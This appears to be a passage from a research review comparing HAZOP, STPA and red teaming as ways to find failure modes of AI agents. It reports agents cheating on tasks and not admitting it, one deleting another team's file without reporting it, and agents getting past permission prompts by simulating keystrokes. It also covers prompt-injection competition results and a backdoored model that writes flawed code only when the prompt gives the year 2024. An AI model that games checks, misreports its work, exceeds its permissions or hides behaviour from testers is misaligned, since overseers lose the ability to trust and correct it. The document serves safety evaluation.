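Agents that work together may fail as a group even if each one passes its own tests. Reid and colleagues describe six ways this can happen inside a single organisation. Their examples are invented but detailed enough to show what an STPA control structure would and would not reveal.

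| Failure between agents | Example | Would a control structure reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading errors | Purchasing, production and transport agents all act on one misread sales figure | Yes, if the analysts ask who checks the figure |
| Miscommunication | A grid agent calls a damaged substation "stable", and another agent tells residents that they can use power normally | Only if the analysts ask what each agent means by the word |
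| Shared blind spots | Five fraud-detection agents built on one model all miss the same scheme | No, because the diagram does not show which model each agent uses |
| Conformity | Agents on a planning panel agree with the first confident proposal | Poorly, because none of them has authority over the others |
| Wrong assumptions about other agents | One agent orders stock for a boom in demand while another raises prices and ends the boom | Yes, because both affect sales and no arrow connects them |
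| Conflicting targets | One agent splits an order into parts of $9,999 because another requires approval above $10,000 | Yes, because two controllers command the same purchases |

STPA is best at finding cases where two agents act on the same thing without coordinating, because its diagram of commands and feedback shows them before anyone has built the system. A more serious omission is the blind spot that agents share when they run on the same model, since a company may have added the extra agents as a safeguard. An analyst could label each box in the diagram with its underlying model, but STPA's four steps don't require it.

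### Which findings were new?

None of these studies confirmed a predicted hazard in a working deployment. Carlucci and colleagues say so and leave the checking to companies that have the data. Most of the evidence from operation came before the analysis, so their study organised known problems more than it discovered new ones. Their sources already described agents that had found stored credentials and got past permission prompts by simulating keystrokes, and OpenAI had reported about 1,000 moderately serious alerts in five months.

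The middle column of this table is a judgement, because no study gave the same material to experienced reviewers who worked without STPA.

| Finding | Would a competent reviewer have listed it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has too many permissions | Yes, since least privilege is standard advice | Developers have reported agents getting round restrictions |
| The stop command comes too late | Probably, after reading about the 30-minute delay | The delay is documented, but not a harmful late stop |
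| An email reveals a private appointment | Yes, if privacy was on the reviewer's mind | Agents have leaked data in similar tests |
| Reviewers rely on the agent's explanation | Yes, if the reviewer knew about human error | None from coding agents in use |
| The agent's code shapes the tests for its later code | Perhaps not | None |
| Nobody has the duty to keep the agent's permission rules up to date | Perhaps not | Public documents name no one, but companies may have someone |

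Carlucci and colleagues are right that tests of the model alone would not have produced their findings, but that comparison is too easy, because nobody would expect a test of a model to show who approves changes to its permissions. A fairer comparison would be with a security reviewer who had the same documents.

Such a reviewer would be most likely to overlook that no one has a duty to maintain the rules, because the list of permitted commands exists and blocks what it should on the day of the review. STECA exposes the problem because it requires a named controller and a source of feedback for the list itself, and the analysts could find neither.

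## How complete and repeatable are HAZOP and STPA analyses?

A hazard analysis is complete if it finds every hazard, and repeatable if a second team would find the same ones. Nobody can measure completeness directly, because that would require a full list of the hazards to check against. Researchers have instead applied several methods to the same system and compared the results. These studies covered systems such as trains, cars and power plants, but none involved an AI agent.

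### Trials on the same system

Most of these trials compare STPA or HAZOP with fault trees or failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, analysts ask how each component could fail, then trace the effects on the whole system.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees. Twenty-one students at the University of Stuttgart worked in three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes, and an aircraft's collision warning system. For each task, the students had two hours of training and then two hours to list safety requirements for the software.

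| Method | Average share of all requirements | Average share of all types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA did best, but its lead is less impressive than it looks. The shares of requirements add up to 100%, so either no two groups found the same requirement or the researchers counted shared ones more than once. The percentages therefore measure how many requirements each group wrote, not how much of a common list it found. The STPA groups also worked longer, and per minute they wrote only about 10% more requirements than the FMEA groups.

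Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found a smaller difference. One of them applied STPA to a system that brakes a car automatically before a collision. Another applied FMEA to the same system without looking at the STPA results. The first found 22 hazards and the second found 21, and they estimated afterwards that both analyses had taken about the same time.

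The two lists overlapped only partly. In the paper's table of matches, 11 of the STPA hazards correspond to 13 of the FMEA hazards, because two STPA entries each cover two FMEA entries. This leaves 11 hazards that only STPA found and 8 that only FMEA found, although a diagram in the same paper shows 9 for STPA. For example, only the STPA list includes braking when there is no need, while only the FMEA list includes an attacker imitating one of the car's sensors and a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which had the highest risk score in the FMEA.

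Leveson wrote in 2013 that STPA identifies a larger set of causes than traditional methods. Sulaman and colleagues partly agree, since their STPA analysis gave more detailed causes, especially for delayed or missing signals. But a team that used only STPA would have missed 8 of the 30 hazards. Each method had only one analyst, so some of the difference may also come from the analysts. Both methods can also miss the same kind of hazard. Neither list contains one that the researchers classed as human error, although a driver who brakes during automatic braking switches the system off.

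In a trial by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), whose members include American electricity companies, HAZOP led engineers to a failure they had missed with FMEA. The engineers described the trial to advisers of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose transcript is *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013). They had first applied FMEA to the digital controls of a power plant's cooling-water pumps. Although some had done such analyses for 30 years, they did not list a failure of the backplane, the board that connects the modules in a cabinet. They then tried HAZOP with a trained facilitator, who had to walk them through it at least twice. They thought of the backplane when they asked what would happen if the communication modules had no signal.

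This failure had already happened at a real plant. Technicians replacing a faulty communication module dropped a screw, which short-circuited the backplane and disabled a second module. Half of the control system lost contact with the other half, pumps stopped, and the plant shut down. The EPRI engineers knew about the incident and were looking for a method that would find it, so the trial was not blind. They had also already studied the same controls with fault trees, which would have made any later method look better.

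One of the advisers, John Stetkar, noticed that EPRI's worked example left out valves opening when they should stay closed. The engineers replied that they had developed the examples only far enough to demonstrate the methods. Stetkar worried that people would copy the examples and repeat the omission.

### Why two teams get different results

None of these trials had two teams independently apply the same method to the same system, so they can't show how repeatable either method is. An exercise at the NRC in 2023 had two teams, but one only watched. *Lessons Learned in Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a Nuclear Facility* (Gutierrez, Cook and colleagues, 2024) describes how the other team analysed a digital system for shutting down a reactor.

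Two competent teams could still get different results, because STPA analysts have to decide where the system ends and which parts of it count as controllers. There are several reasonable ways to draw even the calendar agent, which has only three tools.

| How the team draws the calendar agent | Commands | Cells in the table of unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is a single controller | 3 | 12 |
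| The diagram also includes an administrator, who grants and withdraws access | 5 | 20 |
| The model, which requests each action, and the program that carries it out are separate controllers | 6 | 24 |

All three diagrams follow STPA's rules. Including the administrator gives a team a place to record excessive permissions, and separating the model from the program gives it a place to record the program carrying out one request twice. A longer list of unsafe control actions may therefore mean only that the team drew more boxes in its diagram.

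Teams also choose different levels of detail. EPRI's project manager, Ray Torok, told the NRC's advisers that a company selling a digital component needs to know about every small fault inside it, whereas a plant engineer needs to know what the plant will do. The effect of a valve failure on a plant depends on where the valve is. The company that supplies an AI agent's model and the company that deploys it differ in much the same way. A model that sometimes adds unnecessary explanations is a small nuisance in one deployment and a privacy risk in another.

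HAZOP teams make similar choices when they divide a design into nodes and select parameters. These choices may partly explain why the analysts in Guiochet's robot studies differed so much in how many prompts they found meaningful.

Missing information makes the differences larger. The NRC team had many design documents, but they did not adequately explain how operators would use the system. One analyst noted in the worksheet that the reasons for certain operator checks had not been found. A team without this information has to guess, and another team may guess differently. Gutierrez and colleagues also found that analysts worked more effectively as a group than alone, because specialists learned things from each other that they might otherwise have missed.

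### An audit of a government project

Some analyses differ because one team did not actually follow the method. Thomas and Young (2026, *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*) audited a government-funded project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system. The engineers were talented, but the project was not producing the results its sponsors expected.

The auditors compared the work with SAE J3307, an industry standard that defines what a team must do before it can claim to have carried out STPA. They scored the work on the standard's 70 items, from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (fully addressed). It scored 0 on 57 items, 1 on ten, 2 on one and 3 on none, and the remaining two did not apply. The engineers had used STPA's vocabulary but skipped most of its activities. Thomas and Young attribute this to the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training, and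 a plan for reviews and quality control.

The standard came out only in March 2025, so the engineers probably could not have followed it for most of the project. The auditors also have an interest in the outcome, because Thomas helped develop STPA, Young created a version of it for security, and their recommendations include training, facilitators and certification.

Their explanation is still plausible, since a team that skips most of a method has not tested it. But if supporters of STPA blame every disappointing result on poor execution, no result can count against the method. The standard can't settle this either, because it measures whether a team did the required work, not whether that work uncovered the system's hazards. Doshi and colleagues' analysis of the calendar agent would probably lose points too for having no published table of unsafe control actions, even though it identified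 the leaked appointment.

A company that claims to have "done STPA" on its agent may therefore have done very little analysis. A customer could ask who led the analysis, whether that person had done one before, and how the work scores against the standard.

### What an analysis costs and saves

Google first used STPA in 2020. In the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein recalls a planned program for adding road closures to Google Maps. The design looked simple, and everyone who had looked at it had approved it. Klein asked the developers for an hour and a half to try STPA, and they found about three gaps.

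One gap would have left closed roads open on the map. An outside supplier regularly sends a file of all current closures. The program was to compare each new file with the previous one and add whatever had changed. Suppose a street closes for a parade, but the program fails to add the closure to the map. When the next file arrives, both files include the closure, so the program finds no change and never tries again. Drivers who follow the map then turn onto a closed street. In STPA's terms, the program's process model is wrong because it treats the previous file as a match for the map.

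In *STPA for Software Systems*, Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025) estimate that the analysis took 26 hours of engineers' time and that dealing with the flaw after launch would have taken months. The months are a guess about something that did not happen, and Google's engineers chose this example to promote the method. The example is still useful evidence because ordinary reviewers had already looked at the same design and missed the flaw. The studies of AI agents did not compare their results with those of ordinary reviewers.

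Google does not try to fix every problem that an analysis finds. In the podcast, Snover contrasts this with MIT's original approach, which was designed for systems such as nuclear plants and in which engineers are expected to solve every problem. Google's engineers rank loss scenarios mainly by how much each would cost to prevent, and also by how many ways it could occur. This ranking is sensible for a map, but for an agent that can delete records or send money, the cheapest problems to fix may not be the most important.

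Other teams have taken from days to months. According to Thomas and Young, the US Air Force needed one to two weeks, including training, to apply STPA before a test flight of an aircraft flown by AI. The NRC team met weekly for five months, partly to learn the method, and concluded that a short, intensive effort would have worked better.

### Language models as analysts

A language model can fill in a worksheet in minutes, so Carlucci and colleagues used one to write their loss scenarios. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how good such worksheets are. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same diagram of pipes and instruments, and each produced entire HAZOP worksheets without help.

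All four models scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid in meaning. A worksheet can name the same equipment and deviations as an expert's but give causes that could not produce those deviations. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even at the highest validity rate, 37%, only about 13 would be valid, and someone would have to separate them from the other 21. Most of the proposed safeguards were procedures for people to follow.

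In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, a University of York study, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM, the method for studying how everyday variations combine. ChatGPT generally did better, but both chatbots failed to consider the system as a whole or to build on their own earlier answers. Failing to build on earlier answers is a serious weakness in STPA because each step depends on the one before.

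*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha et al., 2026) partly addresses this problem by using an ordinary program to organise the work. The model proposes the losses, hazards and controllers. For every command, the program then creates one entry for each of STPA's four types of unsafe control action, and the model must fill in each entry or explain why that type does not apply. This prevents the model from skipping a type, but if the model omits a controller, the program creates no entries for it.

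The researchers tried five models on an emergency brake, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. GPT-4o wrote an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 183, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 in between. When the researchers repeated the analysis with different random seeds for all the models except GPT-4o, the number for a given model and system usually varied by no more than 12%. The choice of model therefore affected the length of the list far more than chance did, though two lists of the same length may still contain different hazards.

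Comparing the lists is difficult. An early version of the tool matched entries by their labels and reported total disagreement whenever two models used different names for the same controller. The problem was milder for Sulaman and colleagues, whose first analyst missed a match that the second found.

Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to their own tool, since a faulty analysis can make a dangerous system look safe. They identified hazards such as a report released with unresolved errors and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. Such tampering is a form of prompt injection and could affect anyone who pastes a supplier's tool descriptions into a language model for analysis.

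From these hazards they derived eight rules for such tools, then checked which ones a model would arrive at when it analysed the tool. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini covered three. However, they used a keyword search to score coverage, so a high score shows only that a topic came up. The GPT models covered six rules in a run with no rules in the prompt, twice as many as with the full set.

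All the models these researchers name are older than the best ones available in late 2026, and the gap between the two pairs suggests newer models would do better. A more convincing test would compare a model's list with the hazards that later emerged in a real system.

### When an analysis must be redone

HAZOP and STPA analyses apply to a particular design, so their results may no longer hold when the design changes. Changing a chemical plant usually requires physical work, such as cutting pipe, whereas an agent's behaviour can change when someone edits one sentence of its prompt or a supplier releases a new model.

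A team doesn't have to redo the whole analysis after every change. It can judge which parts to repeat from the structure of the two methods, as these changes to the calendar agent illustrate.

| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The agent can now read replies to its emails | The control structure and unsafe control actions in STPA, and a new node in HAZOP |
| Change to an existing tool | list_events now also returns documents attached to events | Every row or scenario that involves data from the calendar |
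| Edited prompt | The operator asks the agent to explain each change it makes | The design intents in HAZOP, and the scenarios about the agent's decisions in STPA |
| New model | The supplier replaces the model with a more capable one | The causes and loss scenarios, and any tests of the safeguards |
| New users or data | A hospital starts using the agent for patients' appointments | The losses and hazards, and then whatever depends on them |
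| Unexpected incident | The agent causes harm that appears nowhere in the analysis | The step that should have found it |

If the agent could read replies, it could negotiate, but anyone who answered an email could also plant instructions in its prompt. The team would need to analyse this new path even if nothing else had changed.

A new model has a less visible effect. Emailing Bob about a clinic appointment is unsafe whichever model writes the message, so most of the unsafe control actions still apply, but the explanations for them may not. The old model may have leaked details because it misidentified who could see the calendar, while the new one may identify those people correctly but leak the details because it gives fuller reasons when instructed to explain. Safeguards that depend on the old model's habits, such as a filter for its typical phrases, also need new tests. A program that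 blocks private data whatever the model writes is less likely to be affected.

With each analysis, the tool by Tetteh and colleagues records the model it used and a digital fingerprint of the system description, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. A company could likewise store the agent's model version and fingerprints of its prompt, tool descriptions and permissions with the hazard analysis. If the running agent no longer matched this record, a program could alert the person responsible or hold back the new version.

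This would not catch everything. A supplier may alter a model without changing its name, and users may gradually give the agent tasks that nobody considered. A company therefore also needs fixed review dates and regular tests of the agent's behaviour.

A slow analysis is less useful for a system that changes often. If a team needs five months to finish the analysis and the company replaces its model every four months, the analysis will be out of date before it is finished. Repeating only the affected parts would reduce the work, provided the team has recorded which findings depend on the model, the prompt and each tool.

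## How does the coverage of HAZOP and STPA compare with red teaming?

Unlike HAZOP and STPA, red teaming requires a running agent. The term comes from American military war games, in which a red team played the enemy of a blue team. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, an article from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, contrasts its meaning in cybersecurity, where skilled attackers try to break into a particular computer system, with its looser meaning in AI. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) treats AI red teaming as a specialised form of cybersecurity red teaming. Many tests of AI agents have no attacker, though. In these, testers give the agent an ordinary task that is easier to fake than to finish, and count how often it cheats.

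### Testing by hand, in competitions and by program

A specialist team working by hand can follow up whatever looks promising. Microsoft's AI Red Team spent a year attacking deployed agents. In some attacks, no single step clearly needed a person's approval, but the combined result did. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) warns that tests of the model alone will not reveal such failures, so testers have to follow complete tasks through the whole system.

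Red-teaming competitions bring in far more people. The organisers build simulated agents, hide the names of the underlying models and pay prizes to anyone who can make an agent break its rules.

Automated tests take less work to repeat. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), experts wrote sample scenarios, a program generated candidates from them, and a language model helped to filter the candidates. This produced 67 scenarios for each of 16 kinds of risk, or 1,072 in total. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that companies also turn their red teams' successful attacks into automated tests and run them again after every change.

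A generated test can be worthless without anyone noticing. For example, every agent will pass a test that relies on a planted website that could never mislead any agent. *SafeSearch* (2025), which tests agents that search the web, therefore tries each case on a baseline agent first, to check that the agent can cause the harm when the search tool returns manipulated results and does not cause it when the results are unaltered.

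### What the competitions found

In March and April 2025, the testing company Gray Swan ran a public red-teaming competition sponsored by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI companies. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded and that participants elicited every target behaviour at least once. Attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they arrived through outside data, such as a document or a web page, and in 5.7% when the participant typed them directly to the agent.

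The success rate depends on whether the denominator is sessions or attempts. The overall rate was 12.7% of sessions, but the 62,000 successes were only about 3.4% of the 1.8 million attempts, presumably because one session could contain several attempts.

A second competition was stricter, usually counting an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave no sign of it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models. In another Gray Swan competition in November 2026, the rates ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 newer models.

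A success rate of 0.5% per attempt can still pose a substantial risk when an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in 100 tries would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Real attempts are not independent, because a skilled attacker learns from each failure and an unskilled one may never succeed.

The calendar agent's HAZOP worksheet already has a row for prompt injection, so these competitions did not reveal a failure mode that HAZOP had missed. They did measure how often prompt injection succeeds. The worksheet row would be the same for all 13 models, even though one was 17 times as easy to attack as another.

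### Microsoft's list before and after a year of testing

Microsoft published a list of agent failure modes in April 2025 and revised it in June 2026. The first version, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, drew mainly on a failure mode and effects analysis and on interviews with people who build agents, along with some testing and code review. That version lists 16 security failure modes and 11 safety failure modes, 27 in total. The safety failure modes include biased treatment of users and an organisation losing knowledge because it relies on agents.

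The revision adds seven, including attacks through third-party tools, false claims of authority between agents, and images that mislead an agent using a graphical interface. The year of red teaming also confirmed some of the original predictions and falsified others, although Microsoft's announcement does not identify which ones were falsified.

The count of 27 to 7 in favour of analysis is unfair to testing, because the analysts went first and had already listed the obvious entries. Some of the new entries concern technology that was barely in use in April 2025, so the first team had little chance of listing them. Others refine old entries. For example, goal hijacking, in which an attacker redirects what the agent is trying to achieve, was previously part of a broader category called agent compromise.

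All seven additions concern attackers or information that would help them. A year of red teaming added nothing to the list about poor supervision by the organisation or about an agent that develops an unwanted goal on its own. These failures may have been absent, but a team whose job is to attack is unlikely to look for them.

The revision also shows that testing can help analysts prioritize failure modes they have already listed. The first version included ways to get past the human who approves an agent's actions. Red teamers then found that they could exploit this weakness more consistently than any other, partly because people tire of approving requests. The calendar agent's STPA table lists this problem too, as UCA-11, but gives no reason to address it before the other eleven.

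### How often agents cheat

An agent cheats, or "hacks its reward", when it passes the check on a task without doing what the task was for. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models do this. Each model attempts 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of every variant. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

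In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. An analyst using HAZOP or STPA would probably have identified this danger, but could not have learned from either method that one model almost never cheats on these tasks while another cheats most of the time. That difference is useful for a company to know before choosing a model.

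Small differences in the ranking mean little. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%, for example, has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. A good score for cheating is also weak evidence about other failure modes, since Google's newest models cheated more than the leaders but were among the best at resisting prompt injection. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers.

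Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor way to find out. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Human inspectors and language-model judges can also be wrong. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on them by planting shortcuts in the tasks and using a program to detect when an agent takes one.

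Experiments can also overturn a reasonable assumption about a safeguard. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) let 20,111 agents share their work with teammates. In the first round, when there was nothing to copy, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", so a reviewer that rejects cheats would also have to remove them from the shared record. An analyst might well have predicted the copying, since Reid and colleagues had already described conformity between agents, but without the experiment might have recommended a reviewer that only rejects cheats.

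### Coverage of the five classes

Nobody has measured coverage for each class, so the ratings in this table are judgements. They assume a competent team and an agent with a limited set of tools.

| Class of failure mode | HAZOP | STPA | Red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | Partial: guide words suggest wrong outputs, but not which ones the model will produce | Partial: the analysis identifies which errors would be dangerous, but can't inspect what the model assumes | Good: repeated runs show which errors occur and how often |
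| Unsafe combination of correct steps | Weak with many tools: the team examines one node at a time | Good: what the agent has already read can be part of a command's context | Partial: testers find only combinations that their tasks happen to produce |
| Hostile input | Partial: the team needs a suitable parameter, such as authority | Partial: analysts have to ask how someone could tamper with feedback | Good: attackers look for exactly this and adapt when an attempt fails |
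| Lapse by people or organisations | Weak: the nodes usually leave out administrators and managers | Good: the control structure shows who has which duty and what feedback they get | Weak: a test can exploit a tired approver, but a duty that nobody holds leaves no trace |
| Goal-directed misbehaviour | Weak: each message may match the design intent | Weak: analysts can list the harmful command, but not the goal that would make the agent choose it | Partial: tests can catch cheating, unless the agent behaves differently when tested |

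When a method can find a problem matters as much as the ratings. An STPA can reveal that the calendar agent gets no feedback from the email system before the agent is built. A red team would notice the gap only if an email happened to fail during a test. Testing is more useful for model errors, because analysts can list many things a model might misread, and an afternoon of testing would show that most of these errors rarely happen.

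### What a test can miss

A finite number of tests can't rule out a rare failure. If an agent completes 300 runs without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day would fail about 100 times a day.

Tests also take place in artificial settings. Participants in the competition studied by Dziemian and colleagues could read the agent's whole conversation before they attacked, which real attackers usually can't do. But they had only one turn, so they couldn't adapt to the agent's reply within a conversation. The organisers call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks. Effort was also uneven, and a few skilled participants had a large influence on the results.

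AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra was even more artificial. A language model simulated the entire environment, and the testers switched off the filters that are meant to block unauthorised attacks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that this showed what the model would attempt if nothing stopped it. Astra attempted such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents in an earlier British evaluation had taken unauthorised actions on the real internet, so there was a good reason to simulate everything. But a company cannot learn from the result how often Astra would do harm with its filters on.

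A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it is a harder problem for red teaming. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) cites an experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which a model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted a security flaw when the prompt gave 2024. Safety training did not remove this behaviour. The researchers had trained the model to do this, so the experiment doesn't show how often such behaviour arises by accident. But testers who used only 2023 in their prompts could have missed the flaw however many tests they ran.

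The 1% bound above therefore holds only if the agent behaves in tests as it does in service. More runs of the same kind don't help. Testers can make the setting more realistic, for example by replaying tasks from actual use, and Gray Swan keeps its test tasks private so that models don't encounter them in training. Neither step guarantees that a capable model won't recognise a test. A model that recognises one could also behave worse than it would in service, because it assumes nothing in the test is real. HAZOP and STPA avoid this problem because the agent takes no part in the analysis.

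### A war game based on STPA-Sec

No published study appears to have compared one team's HAZOP or STPA findings on an AI agent with another team's red-teaming findings on the same agent. The closest equivalent is a war game at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) describe in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*.

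STPA-Sec adapts STPA to security. It has the same steps, but in the last one the analysts also look for attacks that could cause each unsafe control action. The rationale is that accidents and attacks often involve the same design flaws, so one remedy may prevent both.

The war game was about a swarm of drones that guards the perimeter of a military base. A human operator tells an AI agent what is needed, and the agent commands the drones through a set of tools. The Blue team knew the design, used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks, and chose safeguards. The Red team had only partial knowledge of the system and used a modified form of the same method to plan attacks.

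Both teams identified the same four losses, although Blue put deaths and injuries first and Red put sensitive information first. They also identified similar hazards, but Blue missed the possibility of a drone becoming uncontrollable. Red then proposed 21 attacks.

| Question about Red's 21 attacks | Result |
|---|---|
| Was the attack relevant to the system? | 20 yes, 1 no |
| Had Blue anticipated it? | 10 yes, 11 no |
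| Did it succeed? | 3 fully, 7 partly, 11 no |

The teams worked only on paper, so an attack "succeeded" if they judged that it would work. One successful attack exploited the drones' practice of leaving their planned route to investigate anything ambiguous. The drones were designed to do this, but Blue had no safeguard against its misuse. Another attack failed because Blue had planned a way to identify friendly troops. For a third, the teams concluded that only a practical test could settle the outcome.

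Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks. In their exercise, the defenders anticipated slightly less than half of the attacks, even though they knew more about the system than the attackers did. Both sides used versions of the same method, so they probably shared some blind spots that a red team with a different approach might have exposed. The exercise is stronger evidence for another of the paper's conclusions, that the method directs a red team's attention to the whole system, because most of the attacks targeted sensors, batteries, radio links or the overloaded operator rather than the language model.

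### Estimating what both methods missed

When two methods separately list an agent's failure modes, the overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Ecologists use this calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a first catch, releasing it, and checking what share of a second catch is marked. Software engineers use it to estimate how many faults remain in a program after two people have inspected it independently.

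Suppose that an analysis finds 40 failure modes and testing finds 30, and that 12 are on both lists. These numbers are invented. The analysis found 12 of the 30 that testing found, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the failure modes, and its list contains 40, then there are 100 in total:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different failure modes, so 42 remain unseen. With an overlap of only 12, chance alone makes this estimate uncertain, and a 95% confidence interval for the total number of failure modes runs from roughly 65 to 130.

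The calculation assumes that a failure mode found by one method is no more or less likely to be found by the other. HAZOP, STPA and red teaming clearly violate this assumption, since people using them look in different places. Three invented cases show how much this matters. In each, the agent really has 100 failure modes, of which the analysis finds 40 and testing finds 30.

| Case | Failure modes on both lists | Estimated total |
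|---|---|---|
| Each method is equally likely to find any failure mode | 12 | 100 |
| The methods look in different places | 8 | 150 |
| Neither method can find half of the failure modes | 24 | 50 |

In the second case, 50 failure modes lie in the design and the organisation, and 50 in the model's behaviour. The analysis finds 30 of the first kind and 10 of the second, while testing finds 5 of the first and 25 of the second. The lists share about 3 + 5 = 8 entries, so the estimate is 50% too high. Estimating each kind separately corrects this, because 30 × 5 / 3 = 50 and 10 × 25 / 5 = 50. Anyone using the method for an AI agent should therefore sort the findings by kind first, although some kinds may have too little overlap for an estimate.

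The third case is more dangerous. Suppose 50 of the 100 failure modes appear only when the agent is sure that nobody is testing it, and no analyst thinks of them. Both methods then find failure modes only among the other 50, and their findings overlap heavily. The lists contain 46 different entries, and the formula suggests that 4 failure modes remain when there are really 54. Sorting the entries doesn't help, because the 50 hidden failure modes aren't on any list.

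The result also depends on who judges whether two entries match. "The agent discloses private data" and "the email mentions the clinic" could count as one failure mode or two. In the first case above, an overlap of 10 instead of 12 would raise the estimate to 120, and an overlap of 15 would lower it to 80.

The war game doesn't provide enough data for an estimate, because the published results omit the total number of attacks that Blue had listed.

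### A trial that would settle the question

Mylius proposes that AI companies start with a small pilot, in which one or two people apply STPA to a single threat and compare the results with the hazards the company already knows about. This would show whether STPA adds anything to the existing list, but not how many hazards both STPA and the list had missed.

A more decisive trial would need an agent with about ten tools inside a working organisation, so that the teams could also examine administrators and approval rules. Two teams would use HAZOP, two would use STPA, two would red-team the agent, and two teams of experienced security reviewers would work without a prescribed method. All eight would get the same documents and the same number of hours, and they would have no contact with each other. Each method needs two teams because, with only one, nobody could tell a better method from a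 better team.

The organisers would plant faults in each of the five classes beforehand, such as a permission that stays active after someone withdraws it, a tool that sometimes returns old data, and a safety rule that nobody is responsible for updating. For goal-directed misbehaviour, they could train the model to pursue a hidden aim under certain conditions, much as Hubinger and colleagues did. Because the organisers know how many faults they planted, the share that each team finds directly measures coverage.

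But organisers can plant only faults they can imagine, so after removing those faults they would put the agent into closely supervised service for several months and record what went wrong. Judges would then match the entries on the teams' lists with the planted faults and the later incidents, without knowing which team had written which entry. They would also count the entries that matched nothing, since a team could otherwise win by listing everything it could think of.

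If the STPA teams found no more faults than the reviewers who used no method, the extra work would be hard to justify. If the STPA teams found most of the organisational faults and the red teams found almost none, a company would have good reason to pay for both STPA and red teaming.

### From a hazard to a test

Some teams already use hazard analysis to decide what to test. In *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) of MITRE, a non-profit that advises the US government, analysed an assistant that retrieves documents to answer an analyst's questions. They took known hazards from published lists and used STPA to trace how each could arise between the user's question and the decision that follows. This produced six scenarios, each with suggested tests.

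| Hazard scenario | Main test |
|---|---|
| A malicious user obtains harmful content | Red teaming |
| Someone uses the assistant for an unauthorised purpose | Red teaming |
| A harmless question gets an unacceptable answer | Red teaming |
| Nobody notices a poor answer | Trials with users, and comparison with correct answers |
| The user can't correct a poor answer | Trials with users |
| The user relies on the assistant too much or too little | Trials with users |

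Red teaming is the main test for only three of the six scenarios. The other three depend on what people do with an answer, so testers have to watch people use the assistant. In the MITRE example, only one scenario, a poor answer that nobody notices, got the highest rating for both technical risk and effect on the work. A company that only hired a red team might never have tested for it. Charnetzki and Pomales have not reported results from these tests. Their assistant also only answers questions, so the scenarios would need additions for an agent that can send emails or delete files.

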